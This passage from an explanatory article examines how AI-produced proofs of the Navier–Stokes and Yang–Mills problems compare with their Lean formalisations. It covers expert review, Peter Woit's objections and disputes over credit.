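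Even a correct proof may change when a model translates it into Lean. In another of their examples, the written proof first rewrites a grid of numbers in a simpler form, but the model's Lean proof skips that step and works with the original numbers. Both proofs are valid, but the Lean proof doesn't check the written one.

### Where the Navier–Stokes paper and its code differ

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code. They looked at an equation $N\varphi = F$, in which $F$ is a known function on a two-dimensional surface, $N$ takes the rate of change in a fixed direction, and $\varphi$ is the unknown. The proof needs a limit on how large $\varphi$ and its derivatives can get. If $\|\cdot\|_r$ stands for the largest size that a function or any of its derivatives up to order $r$ reaches, the two versions are

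$$\text{paper: } \|\varphi\|_m \leq C_m \|F\|_{m+4} \qquad\qquad \text{Lean: } \|\varphi\|_m \leq K_m \|F\|_{m+5}$$

where $C_m$ and $K_m$ are constants. To limit the size of $\varphi$ itself ($m = 0$), the paper needs control over four derivatives of $F$ and the closest Lean theorem needs five. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker, because it has to assume more.

The extra derivative comes from a slightly different calculation. Both proofs break $F$ up into waves, put a limit on each wave's contribution and add up the limits. In the paper these limits shrink like $1/r^3$ as the frequency $r$ increases, and in the Lean code like $1/r^4$. On a two-dimensional surface, the number of waves with a frequency near $r$ grows in proportion to $r$, so the paper's total behaves like

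$$\sum_r r \cdot \frac{1}{r^3} = \sum_r \frac{1}{r^2}$$

which is finite. The paper's four derivatives therefore look sufficient, and the Lean proof seems to have used one more than it needed. In a second case, an estimate involving the fluid's pressure, the paper and the code differ in both the limit they prove and how they prove it.

Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, but they say the Lean code shows the theorem is true. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians therefore have strong grounds for believing the theorem but weaker grounds for believing each intermediate result in the paper. This matters most to people who want to learn from the proof, because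 they are likely to reuse those results in their own work.

### Whether faithful translation is possible

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because the ambiguity in mathematical text can depend on unsolved problems. For example, "the smallest even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes" describes a number only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. To know whether the phrase refers to anything, a translator would have to settle the conjecture. Like Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem, this result concerns the hardest cases, and most sentences in most papers don't have this kind of ambiguity.

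Recent experience is more encouraging. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Meta's attempt to formalise 26 textbooks, published in May 2026, turned out to be full of errors. But in September Anthropic formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts concluded that it had worked. In November the start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no one person had fully understood, and outside experts said they were satisfied.

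Axiom says it found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 of the published papers behind that classification. Its formal proof must therefore differ from those papers wherever they were wrong. Because Axiom reported the errors, readers can find out which published steps they shouldn't rely on, which they couldn't learn from a company that announced only that its code compiled.

People had written and used these proofs for years before a computer checked them, whereas the Navier–Stokes proof was new to everyone. Many other new results have no formal proof, including about two-thirds of the hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI released on 6 October. For these, mathematicians have to read the argument or rely on the model's record, as they would rely on the record of Burge's genius, whose reasoning nobody can follow.

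### The Yang–Mills proof

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. But mathematicians had never shown that it makes sense as an exact theory, without simplifying approximations. The Millennium Prize problem is to prove that it does, and that it predicts no massless particles, a property called the mass gap.

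On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the theory exists, but it claimed nothing about the mass gap. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, Woit (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model produced the written proof on 9 September and that the Lean version was finished on 16 October. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and the Lean code has about a million lines.

OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five physicists, chaired by David Gross, instead of publishing it straight away. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said on 3 November that they were checking whether the code's definitions and statements matched the standard ones, and whether the code agreed with the written proof. On 10 November they said they were satisfied that the theory exists. Mint reports that they published the code but said they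 "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

In the committee's statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first, OpenAI's formal theorem was not quite the one announced, because it was slightly too weak to show that the theory the model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed.

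For example, suppose someone wants to prove that 91 is not prime, and the formal theorem says, "There is a whole number greater than 1 that divides 91." Lean would accept a proof that uses the number 7. But the theorem would be true even if 91 were prime, because every number divides itself. The theorem should also require the divisor to be smaller than 91. The number 7 also meets this requirement, but only someone who knows what "prime" means could have noticed that the first theorem didn't establish the claim.

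Anyone who remembers school arithmetic can spot the gap in the 91 example. For Kepler's conjecture, a mathematics student can compare one inequality with the claim about stacked oranges. The Yang–Mills statement depends on definitions from quantum field theory, and very few people know the subject well enough to judge whether those definitions are the right ones.

### Woit's objections and the committee's defence

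In a post titled *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University calls OpenAI's claim to have solved part of the prize problem "extremely misleading". He quotes the official description of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, which excludes "weak existence" as a solution unless the solver also establishes properties such as the mass gap. Woit argues that OpenAI proved only weak existence.

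Weak existence here refers to an argument from compactness, which shows that a limit exists without showing much about it. For example, any endless list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains a sequence that closes in on some value, and one can prove this without finding the value. Similarly, mathematicians can approximate a quantum field theory on finer and finer grids and prove that some of these approximations approach a limit, without knowing how the limit behaves.

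Jaffe, who co-wrote the rule Woit cites, is on the committee that accepted the result. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", according to Mint, though he doubted that it would change how physicists work and guessed that the mass gap was still far off. Their support carries weight, but neither it nor the committee's statement of 25 November addresses Woit's point about the wording. Woit disputes what the Lean proof's theorem amounts to and doesn't claim that the proof contains an invalid step, so running the code again would not settle the dispute.

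He also argued that it made no sense to withhold the 1,147 pages once the Lean code was public. Within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to derive similar documents from it. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releasing results had already called for the Yang–Mills details to come out immediately.

Douglas and colleagues replied that they had not expected or asked for the claim and felt responsible for checking it before passing it on. They compared the delay to the few days that preprint servers hold new papers, and said their own questions were harder and needed more time. They said that checking before release had caught two problems, the weak theorem and the missing credit. But they accepted that a group shouldn't set the policy it applies, and on 25 November they released everything they still held, marked as unassessed.

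The committee has shown that expert checking was valuable, but not that it had to happen in private. Other specialists could have looked for the weakness in the theorem if they had seen the material. The comparison with preprint servers is also imperfect, because OpenAI announced its conclusion a month before outsiders could read the full argument.

### Giving credit and finding the ideas

A proof assistant checks a proof without using any information about where it came from, so the result doesn't show who deserves credit. In its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), the European Mathematical Society pointed out that OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose work the OpenAI paper cites.

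Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on related equations with AI tools, and released their results hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying their unusual approach after word of it spread. OpenAI says it started its project after hearing rumours but never saw their work, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Checking the proofs in Lean could not resolve this dispute, because someone can produce a valid proof independently or by copying.

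The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the committee found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work it relies on. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI has said it will not seek academic credit for its models' discoveries. OpenAI has left outside experts to explain some of the October results and make sure the right people get credit.

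Those experts also have to work out which of the 166 pages contain a new method and whether it applies to anything else. Buckmaster told NPR that a deeper understanding of the Navier–Stokes equations could give researchers new tools for studying complicated flows, and eventually better models of turbulence and of lift in aircraft. Knowing only that a singularity can occur doesn't provide those tools.

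AI systems may help with this by rewriting the Lean code as a readable explanation. Bastounis and colleagues warn that translating back into ordinary language raises the same problem, because someone must check that the explanation matches the code. But a reader can check the explanation itself. If its steps are valid, she has learned why the theorem is true, even if the Lean code proves it another way.
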